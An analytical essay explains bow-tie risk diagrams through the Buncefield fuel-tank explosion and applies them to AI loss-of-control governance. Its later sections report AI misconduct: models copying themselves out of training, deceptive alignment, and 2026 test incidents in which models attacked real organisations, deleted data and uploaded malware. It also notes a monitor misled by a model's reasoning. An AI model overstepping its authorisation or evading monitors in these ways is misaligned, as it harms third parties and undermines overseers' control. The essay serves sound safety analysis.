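# Bow-tie analysis of preventive and mitigating barriers in AI governance

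## What is a bow-tie diagram, and how is it read?

A bow-tie diagram shows how one kind of accident could happen and the barriers against it. The center marks the moment when people lose control of something dangerous. Lines run into the center from the left, one for each cause, and fan out to the right, one for each kind of harm that could follow, so the drawing looks like a bow tie. On each line, the analyst draws barriers, which are measures that should stop the causes on the left or limit the harms on the right. The method comes from the oil, gas and chemical industries and has spread to aviation, mining, railways and health care. Since about 2022, researchers have also proposed using it for catastrophic risks from AI, where most of the barriers are laws, company policies and public bodies. Judging those proposals requires knowing how the method works in the industries where it began.

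The main guide is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Energy Institute, the British professional body for the energy industry, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Its running example is a petrol tank that overflows. This has happened at real sites, and one case is unusually well documented.

### One fuel tank

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north-west of London. This account comes from the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the two British regulators that jointly police major accident hazards, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. The control room display stopped rising while the tank kept filling, so none of the gauge's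 alarms sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipeline, but it failed to work. Petrol started spilling from vents in the roof at 5:37. At 6:01 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

One path through a bow-tie for that tank looks like this:

```
THREAT         PREVENTIVE BARRIERS       TOP EVENT    MITIGATING   CONSEQUENCE


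BARRIER

Delivery       Alarm and     High-level  Tank         Bund         Polluted
exceeds   -->  operator  --> switch  --> overflows -> (wall)   --> groundwater
free space     response        ^
                               |
                            Padlock              (degradation control)
                               ^
                               |
                  Test lever left out of place   (degradation factor)
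```

The **hazard** appears above the centre of the full diagram. It is the activity or material that can do harm if people lose control of it, and it is present even when nothing is wrong. In the conference paper *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), members of the committee behind the book, advise analysts to state the hazard's scale and location, because a vague hazard produces a vague diagram. For Tank 912, the hazard would be "storing up to six million litres of petrol next to an industrial estate" rather than just "petrol".

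The **top event** is the moment of losing control, before any harm. For the tank, it is the overflow at 5:37, not the explosion 24 minutes later. More than 250,000 litres escaped in between, and noticing and stopping the flow early would have left a smaller cloud to burn. Beginners tend to put the wrong thing in this box, and Boult and McCulloch (2017), in *Introduction to the CCPS / Energy Institute Process Safety book*, warn against filling it with a cause, such as corrosion of the tank, or an outcome, such as an overflow and a major fire.

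A **consequence** is a harmful outcome that can follow from the top event. Analysts write down the worst credible case, assuming that no barrier on the right-hand side works. For Tank 912, one box would read "deaths from a vapour cloud explosion" and another "polluted groundwater". Nobody died at Buncefield, largely because the industrial estate next door was almost empty early on a Sunday. The first box should still mention deaths, because the explosion could have happened when the estate was busy.

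A **threat** is a cause that could bring about the top event by itself if no barrier stopped it. Here it is a delivery larger than the space left in the tank. The stuck gauge is a failed barrier rather than a threat, because it cannot cause a spill when nobody is filling the tank. Manton and colleagues make the same point with a car. Failed brakes have no effect on a car parked in a garage, so the threat is driving at speed.

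Preventive and mitigating barriers have different requirements. A **preventive barrier** must be able, on its own, to stop the threat from becoming the top event. Tank 912 had two on paper: the gauge's alarms together with a supervisor who responded to them, and the high-level switch. A **mitigating barrier** acts after the top event, and CCPS requires only that it be able to reduce the consequence. Both kinds must also be effective, independent and auditable. The tank's mitigating barrier was the bund, a wall around it meant to hold spilled liquid. A sound bund keeps petrol out of the groundwater but does little about the vapour rising from the pool inside it, so it belongs on the pollution line and not on the explosion line. The bund at Buncefield leaked badly because the sealant in its joints could not withstand fire.

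When people on site saw the vapour, someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a firewater pump. The regulators believe that a spark from this pump probably ignited the vapour. This is hard to show on the explosion line, because a bow-tie has no standard element for a barrier that makes matters worse.

Two further elements explain why barriers fail. The first, a **degradation factor**, is a condition that makes a barrier weaker or less reliable. It cannot cause the top event, but it can leave the barrier unable to stop a threat. For example, the switch on Tank 912 had a lever that technicians raised during tests to imitate a high level of petrol. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) explains that if they did not then return the lever to its proper position and lock it there, the switch could stop working in normal use while still appearing to work when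 tested. This made an unsecured lever a particularly serious degradation factor.

A **degradation control** protects the barrier from such a condition but does not stop the threat itself. The switch's degradation control was a padlock. Because the padlock does not itself stop petrol, drawing it on the main line beside the switch would make the tank look better protected than it was. The contractor who installed the switch left the padlock off, apparently because the contractor's staff thought it was meant to prevent tampering. The supplier had not told them what it was for.

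The gauge had stuck 14 times in the three months or so before the accident. A defect log would have been the natural degradation control. The depot had one, but the supervisors did not use it consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing. Degradation controls can themselves degrade, and CCPS allows for this with a "multi-level bow-tie", which adds another layer of controls behind the first.

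Time runs from left to right in the finished diagram, but teams build it in a different order. Manton and colleagues recommend starting with the hazard and the top event, then listing the consequences before the threats, because knowing how bad the outcome could be helps a team decide which causes matter. The team then adds the barriers and, once those are settled, the degradation factors.

### Fault trees and event trees

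The two halves of the diagram are simplified versions of two older tools, the fault tree and the event tree. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top of the page, hence the name "top event", and works down to the failures that could have caused it. Logic gates connect these failures. An AND gate means all the failures beneath it must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. An event tree starts with the event and works forward, branching wherever there is more than one possible outcome, such as whether a containment wall holds or leaks, or whether vapour ignites or drifts away.

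A fault tree laid on its side and joined to an event tree at the event they share has the outline of a bow tie. CAA's *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology*, a page by the British aviation regulator, describes the method as a simplified fusion of the two. The degree of simplification varies in practice. MOD's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes the left side as usually a full fault tree and the right side as usually a full event tree. CCPS treats the bow-tie as a qualitative drawing that does not show the logic gates.

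A bow-tie diagram doesn't draw the logic gates of a fault tree, but its left side still implies them. Each barrier there represents an AND, because harm gets past it only if something calls on the barrier and the barrier fails. Several threats leading to one top event represent an OR, because any of them can cause it. The right side is simplified further. An event tree includes the branches on which a barrier succeeds, while the bow-tie keeps only the paths that continue to harm. It also omits circumstances that aren't safety measures, such as the wind or the timing of a spark. These mattered a good deal at Buncefield, where still air let the cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across.

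In return, the industry gets a diagram that people will look at. Manton and colleagues observe that operators, technicians and site managers struggle through the hundreds of pages that other hazard studies produce. A bow-tie puts the causes, barriers and outcomes on one sheet. It also shows what could weaken each barrier, which those studies tend to leave out.

### The arithmetic

The hidden gates say how to put numbers on the drawing: multiply along a line, add across lines. Suppose that a delivery too large for the tank arrives once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Suppose also that the alarm with its operator and the high-level switch each fail one time in ten when needed. Engineers call this figure the **probability of failure on demand**. If the failures are independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no likelier, the tank overflows

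$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

times a year, or once in a thousand years on average. Now add a mitigating barrier, say a detector that senses spilled petrol and stops the flow before much vapour can gather. (Buncefield had none, and Manton and colleagues report that such systems were rare at British petrol depots.) If it too fails one time in ten, the explosion becomes ten times rarer than the overflow, at once in ten thousand years. Even that supposes that every large cloud finds a spark. If only half of them do, the true figure is half as large, and the bow-tie has no place to show it.

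A second threat adds its own share. Imagine that once in a hundred years an operator starts a transfer from a neighbouring tank with a valve wrongly set. The high-level switch closes only the valves on the incoming pipelines, so on this line the alarm stands alone. The contribution is 0.01 × 0.1, which is again 0.001 a year, and the tank now overflows once in five hundred years. The second threat is ten times rarer than the first and just as important, because it has one barrier fewer. In general, if threat $i$ arises $f_i$ times a year and the barriers on its line have failure probabilities $p_{i1}, p_{i2}, \ldots$, the frequency of the top event is

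$$F = \sum_i f_i \, p_{i1} \, p_{i2} \cdots$$

An overflow once in a thousand years is the average rate for one tank, so a company with two hundred such tanks should expect one about every five years.

The safety of a line on the diagram depends mostly on how likely its barriers are to fail. Boult and McCulloch sort barriers into four classes by how often they work on demand: more than 99.9 per cent of the time, more than 99, more than 90, and less than 90. One barrier that works 99 per cent of the time protects as well as two independent barriers that each work 90 per cent of the time, so the number of barriers on a line is a poor guide to how safe it is.

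These figures describe barriers as their designers intended them. Manton and colleagues distinguish this designed strength from **barrier condition**, which is how well the barrier works at present. Many companies mark condition on the diagram in green, amber or red. If the high-level switch has failed, its probability of failure on demand is one instead of one in ten, and the overflow in the first calculation comes once in a hundred years. If the gauge is also stuck, no working barrier is left on the line, and the tank overflows as often as the threat arises, once in ten years. A bow-tie drawn from the design documents would look the same in all three cases.

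CCPS leaves this kind of calculation to other techniques, mainly layer of protection analysis, which covers one cause and one outcome at a time using preset failure probabilities. Some bow-tie software can run this analysis from the finished diagram.

### Where the method came from

Nobody has established who drew the first bow-tie diagram. According to the CCPS book, it is generally accepted that the earliest mention is in course notes by the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) for a 1979 lecture at the University of Queensland, Australia. Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* gives the same date and adds that they may first have been called butterfly diagrams, which descended from the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s.

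The Australian part of this looks like a mix-up. Mark Latham, a former ICI engineer, compiled IChemE's history *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues* in 2017, largely from colleagues' memories. One of them recalled David Gill of ICI presenting the bow-tie on an internal course in 1975. Gill's paper went into the 1979 edition of the course notes, which staff at the University of Queensland received only in 2007. A recollection more than forty years old is weak evidence for 1975, but the notes support an origin at ICI by 1979. Other accounts credit Derek Viner, who taught in Ballarat, Australia, and is said to have sketched the figure for students in 1979. Gill and Viner could easily have arrived at it separately, because both halves of the diagram already existed.

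The bow-tie came into wider use after the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and burned in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the industry understood its own hazards far too poorly. In response, Shell adopted the bow-tie, paid for research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, and became the first large company to build the method into its ordinary management. One of Latham's colleagues remembered teaching it to Shell staff in the Netherlands in 1991 and thought they had not seen it before. By the end of the 1990s, many other companies were using it. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, IEC 31010, whose second edition appeared in 2019, also includes it.

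For most of this time the method had no agreed rules. Companies wrote their own guides and kept them private, and Manton and colleagues judged that the resulting diagrams ranged "from excellent to abysmal". The 2018 book was meant to settle the vocabulary. Older texts use **escalation factor** for what the book calls a degradation factor. The committee changed the name because it wanted to describe what happens to the barrier, which degrades, rather than to the risk, which escalates when a barrier fails. The name for the protecting measure took longer to settle. The committee's 2017 paper used "safeguard", and Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) report in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper with the same title as the book, that "degradation control" replaced it after peer review.

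The British aviation regulator still uses the older terms "escalation factor" and "escalation factor control" for the same things. The newer term has the advantage of leaving the word "escalation" free to describe how one failure spreads to other barriers or leads to something worse.

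## What have AI bow-ties put at the centre, and what belongs there?

The top event for a petrol tank is easy to identify because the petrol is either inside the tank or outside it. AI has no boundary that clear, and researchers who have drawn bow-ties for it since 2022 have put quite different events at the centre. Some chose a step well before anything goes wrong, while others chose something close to the harm. The choice determines which measures count as prevention and what each must achieve.

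### The diagrams of 2022 to 2025

At least six AI bow-ties appeared in these years, most of them no longer than a paragraph or a table cell. None attaches numbers to its barriers, though a quantified AI bow-tie followed in June 2026.

The earliest AI bow-tie dates from 2022. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes it as a map of the controls around the deployment of a harmful AI system. Its preventive barriers included limiting a system's contact with the outside world and deciding not to deploy it, and its mitigating barriers included an off switch. Another early bow-tie put proxy gaming at the centre, where an AI system does well on a measurable stand-in for a goal but badly on the goal itself. It listed limits on the system's resources as a preventive barrier and tools that detect abnormal behaviour as a mitigating one.

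Koessler and Schuett sketched two more. In one, the top event is a model copying itself during or just after training, either because it has access to spare hardware or because it convinces somebody to grant access. Preventive barriers include cutting the computers off from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. Automated searches for copies and an incident response plan are barriers after the event. Oddly, the consequences they list include copies that evade the off switch and doubt about whether staff have found every copy. These are further losses of control, not yet harms, and either could be the top event of its own diagram.

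The other sketch concerns customers who use a model through its API, which lets outside programs send it requests. The top event is that users get round the limits on how much they may use the model, for example by opening several accounts or stealing other people's access keys. Authentication is meant to prevent this. If it fails, alerts for abnormal use and the suspension of accounts limit the consequences, such as users training other models on large amounts of the output. But a usage limit is itself a barrier, so this diagram has a failed barrier at its centre. The equivalent for Buncefield would be a diagram with "high-level switch does not work" in the middle. A better top event would be the company's loss of control over how much of the model's output leaves.

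*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an AI model providing information on how to make biological weapons at the centre. The barriers on the left are filtering the training data and testing the model aggressively before release. Those on the right are checking who the customers are and censoring the model's output. Whether these last two belong on the right depends on how the top event is defined. If the top event is that the model *generates* the instructions, censoring can still keep them from the user, and customer checks make it less likely that the user is a terrorist. If the top event is that a user *receives* them, censoring has to work before the event and moves to the left. A measure can belong on the right even if it was set up before the top event. The bund at Buncefield was a mitigating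 barrier, though it had stood there for years before the spill.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) came closest to industrial practice. Its top event is that a human "loses effective control over a powerful AI agent", meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself. The threats include unplanned abilities and deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The preventive barriers include limits on computing power and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. The mitigating barriers are an internationally coordinated shutdown, a prepared incident response and "human-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a person supervises what the system does.

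That last item looks misplaced, because oversight of this kind is a form of control and the top event is that people have lost control. It could work after the event only if someone else could still control the system by other means. The shutdown has the same problem. If it works, somebody was still in control, so the diagram ought to name who has lost control.

The same paper starts its fault tree example from a harm, an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its event tree example starts from a cause, the release of a model that can produce convincing phishing messages. Both are normal starting points for those methods, but a bow-tie needs an event between a cause and a harm.

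### What moving the centre does

The table takes five measures and places them on the diagram for three different centres.

| Measure | Centre: a developer trains a dangerous model | Centre: people lose control of a running system | Centre: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power for training | left | left | left |
| Tests of the model before release | right | left | left |
| Live monitoring that can halt the system | right | left | left |
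| Cloud provider cuts off the system's servers | right | right | left |
| Emergency services and recovery | right | right | right |

If a bow-tie puts catastrophe at the centre, the emergency services are the only mitigating barrier left on the right, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, there are none. Almost every barrier ends up on the right if the centre is instead the training of a dangerous model.

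The choice of centre affects which measures qualify as barriers, because those on the left must meet a stricter standard than those on the right. A monitor that slows a runaway system without halting it qualifies if the centre is the training of the model, but not if the centre is the loss of control. Moving the centre to the left therefore makes every measure between the old centre and the new one easier to approve.

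The headline number changes too, although the danger does not. Suppose that a developer trains one dangerous model a year, and that the tests, the monitoring and the cloud provider's cut-off each fail one time in ten, independently of one another. People then lose control

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

times a year, and catastrophe follows 0.001 times a year. Those figures hold wherever the centre is. But the frequency of the *top event* is once a year in the first diagram, once a century in the second and once in a thousand years in the third. Two companies could publish the last two figures about identical systems, and the company with the catastrophe in the middle would look ten times safer.

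In industrial bow-ties, a top event is a loss of control rather than a harm, which excludes catastrophe. The rule also excludes training a dangerous model, because a developer does that on purpose and nobody comes to harm as long as control holds. Training such a model therefore belongs in the hazard box above the diagram. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly tends to treat a model's capabilities as the hazard, because the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapon. Touzet and colleagues also call capabilities sources of risk and object to treating them as the risk itself.

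### Three candidates

Theft of a model's weights passes the test. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. When a thief takes them, the developer loses control of something dangerous at a particular moment, before anyone is harmed. But the hazard here is the storage of a valuable file, and the developer may still have complete control over every system it runs itself. Theft should therefore have its own security bow-tie. In a diagram about running systems, it is a threat, because the thief can start a copy that the developer cannot switch off.

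Releasing an unsafe model usually fails the test. Release is a decision, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can reverse it. Gipiškis and colleagues describe gradual releases in which the developer starts with a few customers and can update or withdraw every running instance if problems appear. A company that releases an unsafe model this way has made a mistake but still controls the model, so the release is a threat that later barriers may stop.

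Publishing the weights is different because, as Gipiškis and colleagues point out, a developer can't decommission a model once its weights are out, whether it released them deliberately or lost them in a breach. The developer gives up control on publication, so the decision to publish is its last preventive barrier. Most models with published weights do little harm. The diagram can allow for that if the hazard box includes how capable the system is, just as the box for Tank 912 would include the figure of six million litres.

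Loss of control of a running system also passes, and it matches the hazard most people worry about, the operation of a highly capable AI system. But "loss of control" covers anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to human extinction.

### How much control has to go?

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the definitions of loss of control in use and concentrates on two that came out of wide consultation. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large international panel of experts, defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control".

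These definitions put the top event in very different places. Stix and colleagues observe that the European wording arguably covers things that already happen, such as a system cheating on a test, or a coding system wiping a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. With that wording, the top event would occur every day. The expert panel's wording puts the top event too late. If there is no clear path to regaining control, no barrier on the right side of the diagram can restore it, and those barriers can do little except help people survive.

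Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for loss-of-control scenarios and found 40, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They sorted outcomes into three degrees. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

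The border between Deviation and Bounded loss is about 1.4 billion dollars. It comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least a billion dollars. Stix and colleagues adjusted the sum for inflation. They place each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{damage in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

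so that 550 trillion dollars, their figure for extinction, scores 100. The border scores 62, and every tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The 12 scenarios run from roughly 30 billion dollars upwards, so not one of them is a mere Deviation.

The graph by Stix and colleagues has two axes, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The scenarios rarely include much detail about persistence, so the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both axes. They acknowledge this, but the graph therefore shows one measurement twice and can't reveal a loss of control that does little damage but is hard to end, or one that is severe but brief.

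The three degrees have a further problem in a bow-tie. They are based on dollars of damage, which measure harm, so they can sort the consequences on the right-hand side but can't define the event in the middle. Persistence is more useful, at least as Stix and colleagues define it in words. It combines how hard it is to stop the system from doing anything more with how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already begun, which they compare to halting a row of dominoes as it falls. Both are questions about control, and an analyst can ask them before anyone has counted the damage.

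### When there is no moment

Stix and colleagues exclude one kind of loss, the slow disempowerment of people, because its outcomes are too uncertain to estimate. Chin includes it, and his treatment shows why it fits a bow-tie poorly.

For *sudden* loss of control, Chin names a superintelligent AI as the hazard, its creation of biological weapons and drones as the event, and extinction as the consequence. The scenario comes from a work of fiction. Its event comes late, because people must have lost control some time before the AI built drones, but it does happen at an identifiable moment. For *gradual* loss, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. That displacement takes years, and Chin says gradual loss has no single defining event and no single system behind it. He also expects most of the work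 of managing it to happen downstream, in how societies absorb AI and provide for people, since few would want to prevent useful AI.

One remedy is to measure the state that is slowly changing and choose a threshold, just as a tank fills gradually but overflows only when the level passes the rim. For example, the operator of a national electricity grid might leave more of the balancing to AI systems every year, without losing control on any particular day. Once a year, the staff can practise running the grid without those systems and record how long they can keep it going. If the operator has set the limit at 24 hours, and the staff manage 72 hours in the first year, 30 in the second and 10 in the third, the top event occurs in the third year. This event has a date and comes before any blackout, and the operator can put barriers on both sides of it, such as compulsory training before and emergency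 staffing after.

The threshold has to measure the ability to take back control, because a threshold in money lost would put the harm back at the centre. It must also mark an actual loss of that ability. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get unaided, enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Someone could measure this, for instance by listing what each system may do without approval, but reaching that state makes the hazard bigger without yet removing the ability to take back control.

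An obvious weakness of thresholds is that somebody has to choose them. There is no objective reason to choose 24 hours rather than 20, and an operator who is about to cross a threshold has a motive to change it. A threshold for one grid also doesn't account for a country that could manage without AI in any one sector but not in all of them at once.

The other remedy is to draw several bow-ties and chain them, so that a consequence of one is a threat in the next. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, could be drawn this way. American share indices fell, wiping out almost a trillion dollars of market value, and recovered in less than half an hour. A single very large order set off the fall, and automated trading, which had been introduced over years, drove it further. The top event of the first bow-tie could be that human traders can no longer intervene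 at the speed of the market. One consequence would be that a large order sets off a cascade before anyone reacts. That cascade would then be a threat in a second bow-tie, whose top event is that nobody can halt the fall in prices.

The arithmetic carries over. If the first top event happens $F_1$ times a year, and a fraction $q$ of those cases gets past the barriers on the right and produces the linking consequence, then the threat enters the second diagram at

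$$f_2 = F_1 \, q$$

times a year. With four such events a year, of which one in a hundred gets through, the second diagram starts from a threat that arises 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. A barrier that appears in both diagrams is still one barrier, though, and multiplying its failure probability in twice would make the chain look safer than it is.

Chaining works best when events run in one direction, which they often don't in gradual loss. People who lose their economic role may also lose the political influence they need to set rules protecting that role, so a consequence at the end of the chain can weaken a barrier at the beginning. Koessler and Schuett warn that a bow-tie assumes a linear chain of causes and is therefore unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies. Other hazard methods handle loops better, but chaining can still divide a slow process into steps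 that each have a date and a responsible operator.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the question of what counts as a top event began to apply to real incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January.

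In each test, a model tries to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew. The seven runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into a third party's systems, concluded that they were real, and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

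The threat was a capable model with instructions to attack and a tendency to carry on. "Misconfigured connection" does not belong in the threat box, because the missing isolation was a failed barrier, like the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

Anthropic's own view moved towards this. In July, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence about their surroundings in ways that justified continuing. When its staff reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with clearer signs that the outside systems were real, the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is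 cautious about these rates because the copy really was a simulation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, in a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had also seen Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so if the top event were "the model reaches the internet", an intended part of the test would count as the accident. The wording "an AI system acts on outside systems without authorisation" covers all five cases.

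With that centre, these were top events, and nobody caught them in time. Anthropic had no live monitoring that would have raised the alarm, and it had deliberately switched off the safeguards that accompany its released models, to measure what the models could do. It began looking only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The only barrier that clearly worked was on the right-hand side, where the public repository's own security systems removed the malicious software after about an hour.

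Anthropic could still stop its models, and it halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. The September assessment found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies and no goal beyond the assigned task. If anyone had been watching, they could have ended the runs. So in a bow-tie centred on a developer being unable to stop its system, the incidents stay on the left, as threats that got past several barriers but ended before reaching the centre.

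Buncefield suggests an objection to that reading. The operators there could also have shut off the flow if they had known about it, yet the overflow was still the top event. By the same logic, an off switch gives no control if nobody knows to press it. The objection is sound for the smaller diagram, where the unauthorised act corresponds to the overflow and the deleted records are its consequence. But it shouldn't decide the larger one, because if ignorance counted as inability, every unmonitored run would be a loss of control, including the harmless ones. The diagram could then no longer separate a developer who isn't looking from one who looks, acts and fails, and these cases call for different barriers.

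Chaining two bow-ties keeps both centres. The first has the unauthorised act at its centre and the damage to outsiders on its right. A further consequence on that side, which did not occur in 2026, is that the system or a copy of it keeps running where the developer can't reach it. That consequence would be a threat in the second bow-tie, and the first could lead to the second more easily than the 2026 outcome suggests. When Anthropic reran the research model that had stopped by itself, the model continued the attack in most of the other runs. One of the new monitors that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, as the model had.

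### The working top event

The top event from here on is: **a developer cannot stop, contain or reverse what one of its AI systems is doing.**

If the central event is the developer losing control, the right-hand side can still contain mitigating barriers. A cloud provider may be able to cut the power, or a government to order networks disconnected, after the developer has run out of ways to control the system. The shutdown in the diagram by Touzet and colleagues needed a central event defined this way.

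"Cannot" means that all three of the developer's means have failed or would fail if used. If a system has permanently deleted records but the developer can still switch it off, the system is still under control, and the harm belongs in the smaller bow-tie about unauthorised acts. A system that does not respond to its off switch but is confined to a sealed network is still contained.

The phrase "one of its AI systems" includes copies that run elsewhere. Theft of the weights is therefore a threat, and the top event occurs when the thief starts running a copy. The phrase does not cover gradual loss of control across many companies and millions of users, because no single developer's failure would mark it. That kind of loss needs its own thresholds and chains of events.

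## When does a law, a company policy or a public body count as a barrier?

With a developer's loss of control at the centre of the diagram, an analyst still has to decide which measures can go on the lines on either side. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) lists 831 measures from 13 documents, including a Californian bill and a draft European code of practice. It counts any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, which covers almost anything anyone would propose. Many of the measures are listed without the risk they address, so an analyst wouldn't know which line to put them on. Testing and auditing is the most common kind, with 127 entries. "Risk management" has 125, and the researchers warn that a company could do nearly anything about AI risk and call it risk management.

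CCPS reproduces a drilling contractor's bow-tie for keeping control of an oil well, which shows 20 preventive and 32 mitigating "barriers". Most of the 52 items probably matter, but CCPS thinks that most of them only support a small number of real barriers. Managers who see 52 barriers may conclude that an accident can't happen. When a team applies proper rules for what counts as a barrier, a threat line typically has between one and five.

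### Three tests

The rules are that a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable.

A preventive barrier is *effective* if it can stop the threat by itself when every part of it works. It may still fail sometimes, and the weakest of the four classes that Boult and McCulloch use has no lower limit. Training doesn't meet this test, because even perfectly trained staff can't stop a tank from overflowing without an alarm to answer and a valve to close. In a CCPS example, an operator controls a chemical reaction that produces heat. The barrier is what the operator does. The operator's competence is a degradation control for that barrier, because it can't keep the reactor under control on its own.

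A barrier is *independent* if nothing that disables another barrier on the line, and nothing about the threat itself, would also disable it. CCPS gives an example of a line with four barriers against excess pressure in a process vessel. The control system and the pressure alarm count as one barrier, but if the engineers can show that they use separate instruments, they count as two and the line has five. Independence from the threat is harder to achieve with AI. The Anthropic monitor that Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled is not independent, because it depends on the model it is supposed to catch.

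*Auditable* means that somebody can check whether the barrier works, preferably against a written standard. For a valve, the standard might be a maximum closing time. Standards for people are rarer. McLeod and Randle (2017) set out the position of a British professional body for human factors specialists in *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*. They complain that bow-ties often rely on people but rarely, if ever, specify how well those people must perform. They recommend stating what starts the task, what it involves and when it is complete. A public body could follow this recommendation with an instruction such as "when a developer reports an uncontrolled copy, the duty officer calls the data centre, and the task ends when the servers are off".

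Another reason CCPS does not count training, competence and audits as barriers is that they affect many or all of the barriers at once. It assigns them to the company's management system, which runs alongside the bow-tie. Drawing them under every barrier would clutter the diagram, so each appears only where it is particularly relevant, as with the reactor operator.

Norwegian engineers had faced the same problem earlier. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, discusses the complaint that almost anything may count as a barrier if the definition is broad enough. He therefore requires a barrier to have a direct and significant effect on the course of the accident, and calls anything with only an indirect effect a "risk influencing factor". For example, a third party who checks a piece of work is a barrier, while the checker's competence is a risk influencing factor.

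Sklet also counts inspection for corrosion as a barrier against leaks, whereas CCPS excludes inspection programmes. The disagreement matters for AI because many proposals involve testing and auditing. The analyst can largely resolve it by asking what the inspector examines. An inspector who finds a corroded pipe and has it replaced before it leaks has interrupted a specific path to an accident, while one who confirms that staff service the valves on time is helping to maintain other barriers. Similarly, examining a model to see whether it is dangerous can be part of a barrier, but auditing the developer's paperwork is at most a degradation control.

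### Detect, decide and act

A wall around a tank is a passive barrier, which works just by being there. An active barrier has to do something, and CCPS requires it to have three elements, which detect the problem, decide what to do and act. In one CCPS example, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller determines that it is too high, and a valve closes. In another, a detector picks up a fire, an operator responds to the alarm, and pumps and nozzles spray water. Teams often draw only the last element, such as the valve or the fire pump, which does nothing until something triggers it.

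Institutional barriers are nearly always active, and the three elements translate into questions about people:

- **Detect:** who learns of the danger?
- **Decide:** who has the legal power to order a stop?
- **Act:** who can carry out the order in time?

In a factory, one device often does all three jobs. The high-level switch on Tank 912 was meant to sense the petrol and close the valves without asking anyone. In government, the jobs tend to belong to different organisations, which have to reach each other before the danger has moved on. Suppose that a model is running on rented servers without permission and needs six hours to copy itself elsewhere. The cloud provider's engineers notice after two hours, a ministry takes twelve to sign an order, and the provider needs one to cut the power. All three elements exist and all three work, but the order takes effect nine hours too late. The barrier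 is effective only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

where $T$ is the time before stopping the system no longer helps. A law that names the right authority but allows it a week to decide may be adequate for a model awaiting release and useless for one that is already spreading.

### What kind of barrier is a law?

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sorted barriers into four kinds by how they work. Each kind has a counterpart in AI. Blomkvist, Rankin and colleagues describe the four kinds as follows in *Barrier analysis as a design tool in complex safety critical systems*.

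| Kind | How it works | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
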